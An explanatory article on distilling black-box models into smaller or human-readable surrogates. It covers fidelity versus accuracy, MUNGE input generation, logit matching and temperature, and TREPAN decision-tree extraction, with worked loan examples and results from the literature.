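# Distilling black-box models into interpretable surrogates, from model compression to human-readable code

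## Teachers, students and readable copies

In machine learning, distillation means training one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. The inputs that the teacher labels make up the transfer set. Buciluă, Caruana and Niculescu-Mizil used the method in 2006 to turn large models into small, fast ones. The same procedure can also turn a model that nobody can follow into one that a person can read, called a surrogate, if the student takes a form such as a short decision tree, a list of rules, a formula or a few lines of code.

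The teacher is usually a black-box model, meaning that people can obtain its answers but cannot follow its workings. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, gives two possible reasons: the function may be too complicated for any human to comprehend, or its owner may keep it secret. COMPAS, a commercial tool that US courts use to estimate whether a person will be arrested again, is secret, but its documentation suggests that people could understand it if the company published it. With a neural network, an engineer can often print every number inside it and still learn very little. Craven (1996), in *Extracting Comprehensible Models from Trained Neural Networks*, attributed this difficulty to the number of parameters (hundreds or thousands in a typical network of the time), the way one input's effect often depends on the values of the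 others, and the spread of a single meaningful feature across many internal units.

### A loan model and its two-line copy

Suppose a lender runs a black-box model with two inputs, an applicant's yearly income and existing debt, both in thousands of dollars. It answers "approve" or "refuse". An analyst who cannot see inside submits six applicants, notes the answers, and fits the simplest rule that comes close:

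```
if income >= 40: approve
else: refuse
```

The last column of the table gives what the analyst learns years later, the refused applicants having borrowed elsewhere.

| Applicant | Income | Debt | Black box | Copy | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60 | 5 | approve | approve | repaid |
| B | 52 | 12 | approve | approve | repaid |
| C | 45 | 8 | approve | approve | defaulted |
| D | 30 | 4 | refuse | refuse | defaulted |
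| E | 24 | 10 | refuse | refuse | defaulted |
| F | 70 | 40 | refuse | approve | repaid |

Accuracy is how often a model's answers match the true labels, here whether each applicant repaid. The black box was right on four of the six applicants. Its mistakes were approving C, who defaulted, and refusing F, who repaid. Fidelity is how often a student's answers match its teacher's. The copy matches the black box on five of the six applicants, all but F. It correctly approved F but repeated the mistake on C, so its accuracy is higher than the black box's, at five out of six. For this reason, Burger (2026), in *Target-Model Skill in Explainable AI*, insists on measuring fidelity and accuracy separately, and defines fidelity only relative to a stated distribution of inputs. Measuring fidelity requires querying the teacher but not knowing its internals.

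### The forms a surrogate can take

An if-statement with one condition is about as small as a surrogate gets. With a slightly larger surrogate, the analyst could have matched all six answers, in any of five forms.

| Form | A one-line copy of the loan model |
|---|---|
| Decision tree | Income at least 40? If no, refuse. If yes, debt at most 25? If yes, approve; if no, refuse. |
| Rule list | If debt is over 25, refuse; else if income is at least 40, approve; else refuse. |
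| Additive model | Income of 40 or more adds 2 points, debt over 30 takes off 3; approve if the total is above 0. |
| Formula | Approve if income − debt²/40 is greater than 40. |
| Program | `approve = all(income - debt * 1.1**year > 30 for year in range(3))` |

An additive model, or GAM, adds up one function per input, called a shape function, which is usually a curve rather than a single step. Formulas often come from symbolic regression, a search for a short expression that fits the inputs and outputs. The program loops over three years, increasing the debt by a tenth each year, which a tree could imitate only with many branches.

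All five surrogates have perfect fidelity on the six applicants, but they disagree on a seventh, who has an income of 42 and a debt of 20. The tree, the rule list and the additive model output "approve", while the formula and the program output "refuse", as does the black box. A fidelity figure therefore gives very little information unless it is reported with the inputs used to measure it.

One way to judge the readability of these forms is by their simulatability, meaning how well a person can predict a model's output from its written form alone. Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, asks whether a person could take the inputs and the parameters and work through every calculation in reasonable time. *Learning a Formula of Interpretability to Learn Interpretable Formulas* (2020) tested this with a survey that asked people multiple-choice questions about a formula's output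 and used the share of correct answers as the score. Most readers could work through the two-line loan copy in their heads, but many would need a calculator for the three-year program.

Räz (2024), in *ML interpretability*, looks instead at what a reader grasps in each form of model, and finds that it differs. A decision tree divides the possible inputs into regions and gives each region one answer, so the reader understands the tree through these divisions. The reader understands an additive model through its sum. Changing one input changes the total by an amount that does not depend on the other inputs, so each input's curve makes sense when plotted by itself.

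Both advantages disappear as the models become more complex. A tree of unlimited size can fit any finite data set perfectly, so it can match functions that nobody understands, and Räz concludes that only small trees are readable. A small tree stays readable even when there are hundreds of possible inputs, because it uses only a few of them. An additive model gets harder to follow as inputs accumulate, as its curves become more irregular, and when the modeler adds terms that depend on two or three inputs jointly. Räz treats readability as a matter of degree and offers no cut-off. Lipton argues more bluntly that no linear model, rule list or tree is inherently readable, and that a deep enough tree may be less transparent than a compact neural network.

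Recent work mostly handles the problem by setting limits in advance. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026), for example, caps the depth of its decision trees to keep them simulatable. Such limits reduce fidelity. *Context-Adaptive Inference* (2026) notes that surrogates that follow the target more closely tend to be larger and harder to read.

### Why copy, when one could train a readable model directly

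The analyst could have fitted a two-line rule directly to repayment records, but sometimes that is impossible. *Copying Machine Learning Classifiers* (Unceta, Nin and Pujol, 2019) lists cases in which the training data no longer exist, nobody knows the details of the model in use, or production rules require that predictive performance hold steady over time. A rule trained on repayment records also describes borrowers rather than a lender's model, so someone who wants to know how a particular model classifies borrowers needs a rule trained on that model's outputs.

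The third reason, accuracy, is disputed. Craven argued that on some problems neural networks learn patterns that tree-building methods miss in the same data, so it can help to train the network first and translate it afterwards. Rudin replies that for tabular data with meaningful columns the accuracy gap is usually small or absent. Her example is a rule list that the CORELS algorithm learned directly from criminal records in Broward County, Florida. It predicts an arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offenses, and for anyone with more than three priors. For everyone else it predicts no arrest. Its error rates were similar to those of COMPAS, which takes more than 130 factors. So the third reason holds only where someone has trained a good readable model on the true labels and found it less accurate than the copy, and it is easy to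 leave out that comparison.

### Explaining a black box, or replacing it

The lender can use the copy to explain the black box or to replace it. If the black box stays in service, F is still refused, and the copy gives a false account of why, because under its rule an income of 70 is enough. An explanation therefore needs fidelity to the black box. If the lender switches the black box off and lets the two-line copy decide, F gets the loan and the written rule is the one actually applied. Disagreement with the old model then matters only if it leads to worse decisions, so a replacement needs accuracy, and fidelity is useful mainly for keeping what the teacher did well.

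In *Distill-and-Compare*, Tan, Caruana and colleagues (2018) used surrogates purely as explanations. They trained additive students on risk scores from COMPAS, the Chicago police and the loan company Lending Club. They could not query the models, so they used data sets that already included the scores. The Chicago data allowed a check, because the police had released sixteen features and stated that their model used only eight. The student was trained on all sixteen but gave weight only to those eight. This is decent evidence that a student can reveal which inputs a hidden model relies on, at least when the auditor's data include those inputs.

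One example of replacement comes from the bank BBVA. In *Towards Global Explanations for Credit Risk Scoring*, Unceta, Nin and Pujol (2018) trained boosted trees, an ensemble of many trees whose outputs add up, on 1,328 mortgages from Mexico. The ensemble's accuracy was 0.79. They then used it to label a million synthetic applicants and trained a single decision tree on those labels. The tree's accuracy averaged 0.739 on real test data, compared with 0.72 for logistic regression, the traditional readable choice, trained on the same raw inputs.

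The copy scored slightly higher, but both readable models were less accurate than a rule that approves everybody, which would score about 0.77 because 1,025 of the 1,328 borrowers had repaid. Accuracy is a crude measure when defaults are rare and costly, so the copy may still have been useful to the bank, but these numbers do not establish that. The researchers also put no limit on the size of the tree, and by Räz's standard, a tree grown that way on a million points is not necessarily readable.

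Rudin argues that an explanation that matched the black box completely would make the black box unnecessary, so any explanation kept alongside the original must be wrong somewhere. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) includes a category of "faithful" surrogates, which aim to reproduce the teacher exactly on all inputs or some of them. But it describes most surrogates as approximate, required to agree with the teacher only on a finite set of cases.

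The difference matters legally for someone in F's position. In Austria, a mobile operator refused a customer a contract worth €10 a month because of an automated credit assessment. The Court of Justice of the European Union ruled in *Automated credit assessment* (2025) that people in this position must receive an intelligible description of the procedure and principles "actually applied", and that handing over the algorithm alone is not enough. The court suggested telling them how far different personal data would have changed the result. A readable surrogate seems a natural way to do that, but the two-line loan copy would not work for F because it does not even reproduce the refusal.

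### One copy for everyone, or one for each applicant

The two-line rule is a global surrogate, meaning that it is supposed to stand in for the black box on all inputs. The analyst could instead build a local surrogate, which covers only inputs near a chosen one. To explain F's refusal, the analyst holds income near 70, varies the debt, and finds that the decision changes at about 28. The rule "Approve if debt is under 28" then copies the black box well near F, and F can use it. But it would also approve D and E, whom the black box refuses.

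The best-known method for building local surrogates is LIME, from Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) in *Why Should I Trust You?*. LIME makes many altered versions of an input, runs the black box on each, and fits a small linear model to the outputs, giving more weight to the versions closest to the original. The paper warns that local fidelity does not imply global fidelity, since a feature that matters near one input may not matter overall. A global surrogate has the opposite weakness. *Context-Adaptive Inference* notes that it may end up "smoothing away distinct regimes", as the two-line rule did to applicants with heavy debts. The code for the two kinds of surrogate is similar. *ReasonX* (2026), a tool for querying models through decision trees, builds a global surrogate by replacing the original class labels with the black box's predictions and fitting a tree. For a local surrogate,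 it first generates a neighborhood around the chosen case, then labels the data and fits a tree in the same way.

However, "local" has to be defined each time. Burger took 50 points at which a small neural network was almost undecided between two classes and fitted a local surrogate around each, using 3,000 random variations. The squared gap between the two models' probabilities averaged 0.054 over the whole sampled neighborhood, but 0.109 close to the point itself, where the explanation was supposed to apply. Distant samples, where the two models agreed more closely, had lowered the overall average.

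### Copying answers, or reading the internals

So far the analyst has used only the teacher's answers. Unceta and colleagues study the most restricted case, in which the analyst has no training data, cannot see the model's internals, and receives only a class from the teacher, without a probability. Working from answers alone is appealing because any model that can be queried can serve as the teacher. Other methods use the model's internals. Many of the early ones that Craven reviews split a neural network into units, wrote rules for each unit, and combined the rules. Craven calls these methods "local" because they work unit by unit; the term does not refer to the neighborhood of an input. They need full access to the network and often work only for particular network designs.

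In return, they provide information about how the model reaches its answers. Suppose an engineer at the lender inspects the loan model and finds a unit that switches on, and forces a refusal, whenever debt exceeds 40 percent of income. This rule explains the model's answers for F and the seventh applicant, as well as the flip at 28, which is 40 percent of 70. The original six answers fit this rule and a flat debt ceiling of 25 equally well, so the analyst could have told the two apart only by asking about more applicants or by looking inside the model.

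## How a student learns from a teacher's answers

Nothing confines the analyst of the loan model to six applicants. A teacher will label as many inputs as anyone submits, including applicants who do not exist. Distillation relies on this, and the usual recipe fits in four lines of code:

```
teacher.fit(inputs, true_labels)
more_inputs = invent(inputs)
scores = teacher.predict(more_inputs)
student.fit(more_inputs, scores)
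```

An analyst copying someone else's model skips the first line. Where real unlabeled inputs are plentiful, as with photographs or recorded speech, the second line involves collecting inputs rather than generating them. In the last line, the training procedure minimizes the average gap between the student's outputs and the teacher's over the transfer set. A neural network does this through many small changes to its weights. A tree can treat the teacher's score as a number to predict, as in ordinary regression.

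### Small networks in place of large ensembles

Buciluă, Caruana and Niculescu-Mizil wanted to shrink ensembles, which pool the outputs of many models. Pooling usually improves accuracy because the models make different mistakes, but each prediction requires running every model. *Model Compression* (2007), a recorded talk on their method, describes the best ensembles as big and slow.

They solved this by training one small neural network on the ensemble's answers. Ba and Caruana (2014) report in *Do Deep Nets Really Need to be Deep?* that these networks had 1,000 times fewer parameters than the ensembles and were often just as accurate. Bodensteiner (2020) reports in *Knowledge distillation* that the 2006 experiments covered eight two-class tasks, with students of 4 to 256 hidden units (the units between a network's inputs and outputs).

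Later descriptions disagree about the form of the ensemble's labels. Bodensteiner writes that they were hard labels, which give only the name of the winning class. *Do Deep Convolutional Nets Really Need to be Deep and Convolutional?* (Urban, Geras and colleagues, 2016) describes real-valued scores, and *Fast, Accurate, and Simple Models for Tabular Data via Augmented Distillation* (Fakoor, Mueller and colleagues, 2020) describes probabilities that the student learned to predict by regression. The labels were more likely scores, since Caruana co-wrote the paper by Urban and colleagues.

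Researchers were querying models to copy them before 2006. Craven's TREPAN did so a decade earlier to turn a neural network into a decision tree. In *Using A Neural Network to Approximate An Ensemble of Classifiers*, Zeng and Martinez (2000) trained a single network on the votes of ten networks.

Bodensteiner repeated the exercise on 19 two-class tabular data sets, with random forests, boosted trees and support vector machines as teachers and 100,000 labeled inputs for each student. On all 19, the student network was more accurate than a network fitted directly to the true labels, usually by one to three percentage points. The student came within one point of its teacher's accuracy on 17 data sets, but was almost ten points less accurate on one of the other two, so a large transfer set does not guarantee that the student will match its teacher.

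### Inventing inputs with MUNGE

A bank or a hospital rarely has spare unlabeled records, so the analyst has to make some up. The easy way is to draw each attribute separately from the values seen in the data, which is roughly what Zeng and Martinez did. But this loses the links between attributes and can produce a 19-year-old with thirty years of employment. A small student then uses part of its limited capacity learning the teacher's answers for impossible records.

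MUNGE, the generator that Buciluă and colleagues devised, avoids most such combinations by mixing only examples that already resemble each other. Bodensteiner gives it in pseudo-code, and the blog post *Model Compression and MUNGE* gives it in Python. It works as follows:

1. Rescale every numeric attribute to run from 0 to 1, and pair each example with its nearest neighbor, the other example most similar to it overall.
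2. Make a copy of the data and go through it example by example. For each attribute, with a set probability, redraw the value around the neighbor's value, and redraw the neighbor's value around the example's. If the attribute is a category, such as marital status, simply swap the two.
3. Store the altered copy, go back to the original data, and repeat until there are enough examples.

The redraws come from a normal distribution. Its standard deviation is the distance between the two values divided by the variance parameter, which the analyst chooses.

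Suppose an example has the value 0.2, its neighbor has 0.6, and the variance parameter is 2. The standard deviation is |0.2 − 0.6| / 2 = 0.2. The example's new value is drawn from a bell curve centered on 0.6, so about two draws in three land between 0.4 and 0.8. The neighbor's new value is drawn from a curve centered on 0.2 with the same spread, so about one draw in six falls below 0, lower than anything in the original data. Raising the variance parameter to 8 would cut the standard deviation to 0.05 and make the redraw almost a swap. If the two values are equal, the standard deviation is zero and neither value changes, so the redraw preserves any values that close neighbors share.

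The author of *Model Compression and MUNGE* found the output very sensitive to both settings. Bodensteiner tuned them afresh for every data set.

### How much the inputs matter

*Distilling Model Knowledge* (Papamakarios, 2015) measured how the training inputs affect the student. The teacher was an ensemble of 30 networks that recognized handwritten digits with 98.7 percent accuracy. The digits came from MNIST, a standard collection of 60,000 training images and 10,000 test images. The student had a tenth as many hidden units as one member of the ensemble. Papamakarios trained it on real images, on images from a generative model (a model that produces new examples resembling its training data), and on random noise. The teacher stayed the same throughout, but in the last column both the student and the generative model had only a tenth of the images.

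| What the small network learned from | All images | A tenth of the images |
|---|---|---|
| Real images, true labels, no teacher | 97.1% | 94.4% |
| Real images, teacher's labels | 97.5% | 94.6% |
| Generated images, teacher's labels | 97.6% | 96.6% |
| Random noise, teacher's labels | 92.0% | 85.0% |

Noise is clearly the worst choice, though surprisingly it does work to some extent. The last column is more useful to someone with little data. Having the teacher relabel the same few images gained 0.2 points, within the margin of error, while having it label new images gained 2.2. Most of the benefit in this experiment came from giving the teacher more images to label.

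Papamakarios also got more out of few images by training the student to match how the teacher's outputs change when each pixel changes slightly, rather than the outputs themselves. With a tenth of the real images, this student reached 96.4 percent accuracy, compared with 94.6 percent for matching the outputs. With all the images, it was about one percentage point less accurate than matching the outputs. The method requires the teacher's derivatives, which an outsider querying a secret model does not have.

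Fakoor and colleagues give a mathematical account of why extra inputs help and when they stop helping. Someone who trains a teacher on a data set and then a student on the same examples pays twice for the data set's small size, once in each fit. Invented inputs reduce the second cost. With probability at least 1 − δ,

```
gap on real inputs  ≤  gap on invented inputs
                       + √((V − log δ) / m)
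                       + distance between real and invented inputs
```

Here *m* is the number of invented inputs and *V* grows with the flexibility of the student. The middle term shrinks toward zero as *m* grows. The last term does not change with *m*, so inventing more applicants does not reduce the error that comes from their being unrealistic.

Mosca and Magoulas (2017), in *Distillation of Deep Learning Ensembles as a Regularisation method*, conclude that for images it is better to reuse the teacher ensemble's training data than to invent inputs from scratch. Almost no arrangement of pixels is a picture of anything, so the teacher's answer to an invented image will probably be irrelevant to the task. Reusing the training images makes sense when the student will replace the teacher, because it then needs to be accurate on real cases. An auditor may prefer invented inputs, since odd ones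 can reveal teacher behavior that ordinary ones never trigger, and Mosca and Magoulas accept that invented data should make the student match the teacher more closely.

### Training on logits

So far, the teacher's "score" could mean several things. Most neural classifiers compute a raw number for each class, called a logit, then convert the logits to probabilities with the softmax function. Softmax raises *e* to the power of each logit and divides each result by their total, so the probabilities add up to 1.

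Ba and Caruana argue that the student should learn the teacher's logits. If a teacher's logits for three classes are 10, 20 and 30, softmax turns them into probabilities of about 0.000000002, 0.00005 and 0.9999. A student trained on these probabilities with cross-entropy, the usual loss function, will concentrate on the third class and tend to ignore the other two, although the teacher scored the second far above the first. The logits are evenly spaced, and when the student learns them directly, an error of a given size counts the same for every class. Softmax also discards some of what the teacher computed, since logits of −10, 0 and 10 would produce exactly the same probabilities.

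Ba and Caruana therefore trained their students to minimize the squared difference between the students' logits and the teacher's. They also tried matching probabilities, using either squared error or a standard measure of the distance between distributions, but matching logits worked better than both.

The main test used TIMIT, a collection of recorded speech in which the model has to identify phones, the individual sounds. The teacher was an ensemble of nine deep convolutional networks, which apply the same small filters at many positions in their input. The students were shallow networks with a single layer of nonlinear hidden units. Ba and Caruana had no extra recordings, so they removed the labels from the 1.1 million training examples and used those inputs as the transfer set.

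| Model | Trained on | Parameters | Phone error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shallow, 8,000 units | True labels | 12 million | 23.1% |
| Shallow, 400,000 units | True labels | 180 million | 23.6% |
| Deep, three hidden layers | True labels | 12 million | 21.9% |
| Shallow, 8,000 units | Teacher's logits | 12 million | 21.6% |
| Shallow, 400,000 units | Teacher's logits | 180 million | 20.0% |
| Teacher ensemble | True labels | 125 million | 18.5% |

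Making the shallow network fifty times wider did not help when it was trained on the true labels. When trained on the teacher's logits, the narrow network slightly outperformed a deep one of the same size, and the wide network came within 1.5 points of the ensemble. The wide student has more parameters than all nine teachers together, so it is not a compressed model, but it shows that a shallow network can represent a function that it fails to learn from the true labels. Ba and Caruana infer that a function's complexity is separate from the size of the model needed to learn it. That is encouraging for anyone seeking a short, readable version of a large model, although a network with 400,000 hidden units is far from short or readable.

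### Why a student can beat the same model trained on true labels

Ba and Caruana suggest four reasons why a teacher's labels can be better than the original ones, and the loan example fits most of them.

Some true labels are recorded incorrectly. If a clerk entered a repaid loan as a default, a teacher trained on thousands of loans will probably still score that applicant like similar ones, and the student learns from that score instead of the wrong label. Outcomes may also depend on facts missing from the inputs. Applicant C might have defaulted because of an illness, which no model could predict from income and debt. The teacher's score depends only on those two inputs, so the student does not have to fit the effect of the illness.

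When the true pattern is too intricate to learn from the available data, the teacher provides a smoother version of it. The teacher's scores also contain more information than labels do. On TIMIT, a true label marks one of 183 classes as correct and the rest as wrong, whereas the teacher gives each class a score. For the lender, scores of 0.98 for A and 0.55 for C would show that C is close to the border between approval and refusal, which two "approve" labels would not show.

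All four effects make it harder for the student to overfit, that is, to learn accidental patterns in the training data that do not recur in new data. In the TIMIT experiments, the shallow networks trained on true labels soon began to overfit, but the students did not. Ba and Caruana expected that better training methods for shallow networks might remove part of the teacher's advantage.

### Temperature

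Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015), in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, kept the probabilities but softened them first. They divided every logit by a number *T*, the temperature, before applying softmax:

```
q_i = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)
```

Here *z_i* is the logit for class *i* and *q_i* the resulting probability. A temperature of 1 gives ordinary softmax. Higher values bring the small probabilities up to where they can affect training, as with the logits 10, 20 and 30:

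| Temperature | Class 1 | Class 2 | Class 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.000000002 | 0.00005 | 0.99995 |
| 10 | 0.09 | 0.24 | 0.67 |
| 100 | 0.301 | 0.332 | 0.367 |

Teacher and student use the same high temperature during training, and the student uses a temperature of 1 afterwards. Hinton and colleagues found that it helped to add a second, usually much smaller, loss term that rewards the student for predicting the true labels.

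At a temperature of 100 the three probabilities are almost evenly spaced, just like the logits, which suggests that softening and logit matching are related. Hinton and colleagues prove it. Write *v_i* for the teacher's logits, *p_i* for its softened probabilities, and *z_i* and *q_i* for the student's. Training changes each student logit in proportion to the slope of the loss, which is (*q_i* − *p_i*)/*T*. When *T* is large, exp(*z_i*/*T*) is close to 1 + *z_i*/*T*. If the logits for each input also average zero, the sum in the denominator is simply *N*, the number of classes, and the slope becomes

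```
(q_i − p_i) / T  ≈  (z_i − v_i) / (N · T²)
```

Apart from the constant 1/(*N*·*T*²), this is the slope of ½(*z_i* − *v_i*)², the squared error on the logits. Ba and Caruana's method is thus the high-temperature limit of the other method, except that making the logits average zero removes the distinction between 10, 20, 30 and −10, 0, 10, which Ba and Caruana wanted to keep. That distinction never affects a probability, so a student that ignores it can still reproduce every answer. The constant shrinks as the temperature rises, so when true labels are mixed in, multiplying the soft part of the loss by *T*² keeps its weight from falling.

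On MNIST, a large network with two layers of 1,200 units made 67 errors on the test images. A small network with two layers of 800 units made 146 errors when trained only on the true labels, and 74 when also trained to match the large network's outputs at a temperature of 20. The comparison somewhat favors distillation, because the large network was trained with several techniques against overfitting, including randomly shifted training images, while the small network trained only on true labels had none. Still, the distilled network never saw shifted images either, so it must have gained some of their benefit through the large network's outputs.

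The best temperature depended on the student's size. With 300 or more units per layer, all temperatures above 8 worked about equally well. A student with only 30 units per layer, which is still larger than most readable surrogates, did clearly better at temperatures between 2.5 and 4. Lower temperatures give less weight to classes that the teacher considers very unlikely, and Hinton and colleagues take the result to mean that a student too small to copy everything does better to ignore those classes.

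### What soft labels add

A teacher's probabilities, or soft labels, carry information about how classes resemble each other. *Multimodal Emergency Vehicle Classification via Audio-Visual Transformers and Knowledge Distillation* (2026) gives the example of a recorded police siren that a teacher scores as 0.72 police car, 0.15 ambulance, 0.07 fire engine and 0.06 road noise. From these scores, a student can learn that police cars and ambulances sound alike, which it couldn't learn from the true label, "police car", alone. Hinton called this extra information "dark knowledge", and the term is still used.

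Hinton and colleagues tested how much a student can learn from a teacher's answers by removing every 3 from the MNIST transfer set. The student had never seen a 3, yet it misclassified only 133 of the 1,010 in the test set. Most of the errors occurred because its baseline score for 3s was too low. After the researchers raised the baseline, it classified 98.6 percent of the 3s correctly. They chose the correction by looking at test performance, so the 98.6 percent figure is optimistic, but even the uncorrected result would be impossible if the teacher's labels for other digits contained no information about 3s.

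They also trained a speech model on 3 percent of its usual data. It classified 44.5 percent of short audio frames correctly when trained on true labels and 57.0 percent when trained on soft labels, close to the 58.9 percent of a model trained on all the data. The teacher had learned from the full data set, so its soft labels carried information from the 97 percent that the student was not trained on. *Dataset distillation for memorized data* (2025) shows that soft labels can carry isolated facts as well as general patterns. Teachers in that study memorized a set of examples, and students trained on soft labels for some of them learned nontrivial information about the others.

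Many commercial models return only the predicted class, so a student trained on their answers has no soft labels to learn from. Zeng and Martinez compared students trained with and without soft labels on 16 data sets. Students trained on only the ensemble's winning class averaged 78.1 percent accuracy and agreed with the ensemble on 91.6 percent of test cases. Students trained on each class's share of the votes (soft labels) averaged 78.8 percent accuracy and 93.7 percent agreement. A network trained on the true labels averaged 77.1 and 88.5 percent.

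Fakoor and colleagues ran a similar comparison with MUNGE inputs and found that the results depended on the number of classes. The table gives average accuracy, using the best of four kinds of student on each data set.

| | Two classes | More than two classes |
|---|---|---|
| True labels only | 82.9% | 80.8% |
| MUNGE, hard teacher labels | 83.6% | 81.0% |
| MUNGE, soft teacher labels | 83.7% | 82.8% |
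| Teacher | 84.4% | 83.8% |

With two classes, there is only one wrong answer, so the student has no relations among wrong answers to learn. Hard labels did nearly as well as soft ones in this case, and the differences were small enough to be due to chance. With more classes, hard labels lost most of the gain.

Mosca and Magoulas disagree that soft labels are needed, and dropped them because the labels made little difference with ensembles of deep convolutional networks. On MNIST, students trained on hard teacher labels had error rates of 0.49 to 0.55 percent, lower than those of the ensembles they copied and the 0.66 percent of a single network trained on true labels. These students had plenty of images and were as large as the ensembles' individual members, so the result may not hold for small students with little data.

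The amount of data also affects how soft the labels should be. *Grounding and Enhancing Informativeness and Utility in Dataset Distillation* (2026) trained students on small sets of synthetic images. The softer labels of a half-trained teacher worked better with one image per class, but a fully trained teacher's labels worked better with ten or fifty.

### Small, but still unreadable

Good labels cannot make up for a student of the wrong form. Urban and colleagues trained students to copy an ensemble of 16 deep convolutional networks that was 93.8 percent accurate on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten categories. Students with four convolutional layers reached 92.6 percent, students with one reached 87.7, and students with none stayed below 75, however many layers or parameters they had. A student with two convolutional layers and a million parameters did slightly better than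 a student with one convolutional layer and 31 million parameters. The teacher's labels helped at every depth, and helped the shallowest convolutional networks most, but did not close the gap. Requiring the student to be a tree or a formula restricts it far more than removing a few layers.

None of the students described so far is a surrogate. Fakoor and colleagues call distilled models "less opaque" than the ensembles they replace, but theirs are boosted trees, random forests and neural networks, which nobody can follow by reading. The digit recognizer that Papamakarios trained has only 80 hidden units, but writing it out would still take about 41,000 numbers.

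## Trees and rules that imitate a network

Researchers began turning neural networks into readable rules in the late 1980s. Many of the early methods that Craven reviews searched for rules by proposing an if-then rule, testing it against the network, and keeping it if it held. The main obstacle was the number of candidates. With *n* yes-or-no inputs there are 3ⁿ possible rules, or about 3.5 billion for twenty inputs, because a rule can require each input to be true or false, or ignore it.

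*Extracting Rules from Artificial Neural Networks with Distributed Representations* introduces validity interval analysis, a method for proving candidate rules correct. To test a rule, Thrun assumes that some input meets its conditions but gets the opposite answer, then works out which values each unit of the network could take. If no values remain, the rule must hold. Thrun tried this on a network that models a robot arm, to find which joint angles would drive the arm into its table. On average, 11 rules covered half of all joint positions, but 10,000 rules covered only 84.4 percent, because rules near the boundary between safe and unsafe positions had to cover smaller and smaller regions.

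### How TREPAN grows a tree

In *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks*, Craven and Shavlik gave up proof in favor of a short approximation. Their algorithm, TREPAN, uses the network as an oracle that will classify any input, and grows a decision tree from the classifications. The name alludes to the old surgical practice of drilling a hole in the skull and, according to Craven, also stands for "trees parroting networks".

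An ordinary tree-growing program, such as the widely used C4.5, looks for the question that best separates the classes, divides the training examples by the answer, and repeats the process on each part. Each split leaves fewer examples for choosing the next question. If a data set has 300 patients, four rounds of even two-way splits leave about 19 at each node, so the program chooses the lower questions on very little evidence.

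TREPAN avoids this by generating more examples. It first replaces the true labels of the training examples with the network's predictions. Before choosing a question at any node, it collects at least 1,000 examples that belong there. If too few training examples reach the node, TREPAN generates inputs that satisfy every condition on the path from the top of the tree, and the network labels them. In the loan example, if the path so far were "income at least 40, debt over 25", TREPAN would generate only applicants who meet both conditions.

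Like Zeng and Martinez's method, TREPAN draws each feature of an invented input separately, which loses the links between features. The version in Craven's thesis restores some of these links by re-estimating the distributions at each node from only the training examples that reach it. Below the condition "age under 20", for instance, it would draw years of employment from the records of teenagers. A local estimate based on few examples can be worse than a general one, so TREPAN uses it only if it differs significantly, by a statistical test, from the estimate higher in the tree.

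A node can also test several conditions at once. An m-of-n split lists *n* conditions and checks whether at least *m* are true, such as at least two of "income over 40", "debt under 25" and "five years in the same job". TREPAN starts from the best single condition and adds others one at a time, either keeping *m* the same or raising it by one, as long as the split improves. Such splits suit neural networks, whose units also add up evidence and compare the total with a threshold. They can also make trees much smaller. A tree with one condition per node needs 252 leaves to check whether at least five of nine independent conditions are true.

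Most tree programs finish one branch before starting the next. TREPAN always expands the node where the tree has the most fidelity to gain, which it scores as

```
score(node) = reach(node) × (1 − fidelity(node))
```

Reach is the estimated share of inputs that arrive at the node, and fidelity is the share of those on which the tree agrees with the network. A node that receives half of all inputs and agrees with the network on 90 percent of them scores 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05. A node that receives a tenth of the inputs and agrees on 60 percent scores 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.04, so TREPAN expands the busier node first, even though its fidelity is higher. An analyst who stops early therefore still has a tree that covers the common cases.

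A node becomes a leaf when the network gives nearly all its inputs the same class. TREPAN keeps querying the network until the evidence for this is strong enough. In the experiments, the chance that the most common class made up less than 95 percent of the inputs had to be below 5 percent. The analyst also limits the size of the whole tree. Craven and Shavlik set the limit at 15 internal nodes (nodes that contain a question).

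### What the TREPAN trees achieved

Craven and Shavlik tested the algorithm on four tasks: diagnosing heart disease in 303 patients, recognizing promoters (DNA sequences where gene copying begins), recognizing stretches of DNA that code for proteins, and predicting the party of members of Congress from their votes. The C4.5 trees learned directly from the true labels.

| Task | Network accuracy | C4.5 accuracy | TREPAN accuracy | TREPAN fidelity | C4.5 internal nodes | TREPAN internal nodes |
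|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | 84.5% | 71.0% | 81.8% | 94.1% | 17.5 | 11.8 |
| Promoters | 90.6% | 84.4% | 87.6% | 85.7% | 11.2 | 9.2 |
| Protein coding | 94.1% | 90.3% | 91.4% | 92.4% | 155.0 | 10.0 |
| Voting | 92.2% | 89.2% | 90.8% | 95.9% | 20.1 | 11.2 |

The copied trees were more accurate than the directly trained ones on every task, though the difference on promoters was not statistically significant. On heart disease, TREPAN closed four fifths of the gap between C4.5 and the network, but on protein coding it closed less than a third. The m-of-n splits alone do not explain the advantage. Craven and Shavlik also ran ID2-of-3, which uses such splits but learns from the true labels, and it was less accurate than TREPAN on all four tasks, reaching only 74.6 percent on heart disease.

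The promoter tree matched the true labels slightly more often than it matched the network it imitated. It disagreed with the network on about one sequence in seven, so it worked less well as an explanation of the network than as a classifier.

The protein-coding trees differ most in size: TREPAN's has 10 internal nodes and C4.5's has 155. Node counts understate the size of TREPAN's trees, because one node can hold many conditions. Counted by conditions, TREPAN's protein-coding tree is still much smaller, at 36 against 155, but its heart-disease tree is slightly larger than C4.5's, at 20.8 against 17.5. C4.5 also had no size limit, and Craven and Shavlik do not report how accurate its protein-coding tree would have been if cut to ten nodes. They used size as a stand-in for readability and did not ask anyone to read the trees.

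### Model extraction

In *Interpreting Blackbox Models via Model Extraction*, Bastani, Kim and Bastani (2017) returned to generating inputs for each node, but with ordinary one-condition splits. Their algorithm first fits a mixture of bell curves to the training inputs. Each component treats the features as independent, but several components together can represent groups, such as young applicants with short work histories. The algorithm then draws new inputs for a node directly from the part of this distribution that satisfies the node's conditions.

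The alternative is to draw inputs from the whole distribution and discard those that do not reach the node, as Breiman and Shang did in 1996. If only one input in 200 reaches a deep node, the splits there are again based on little data.

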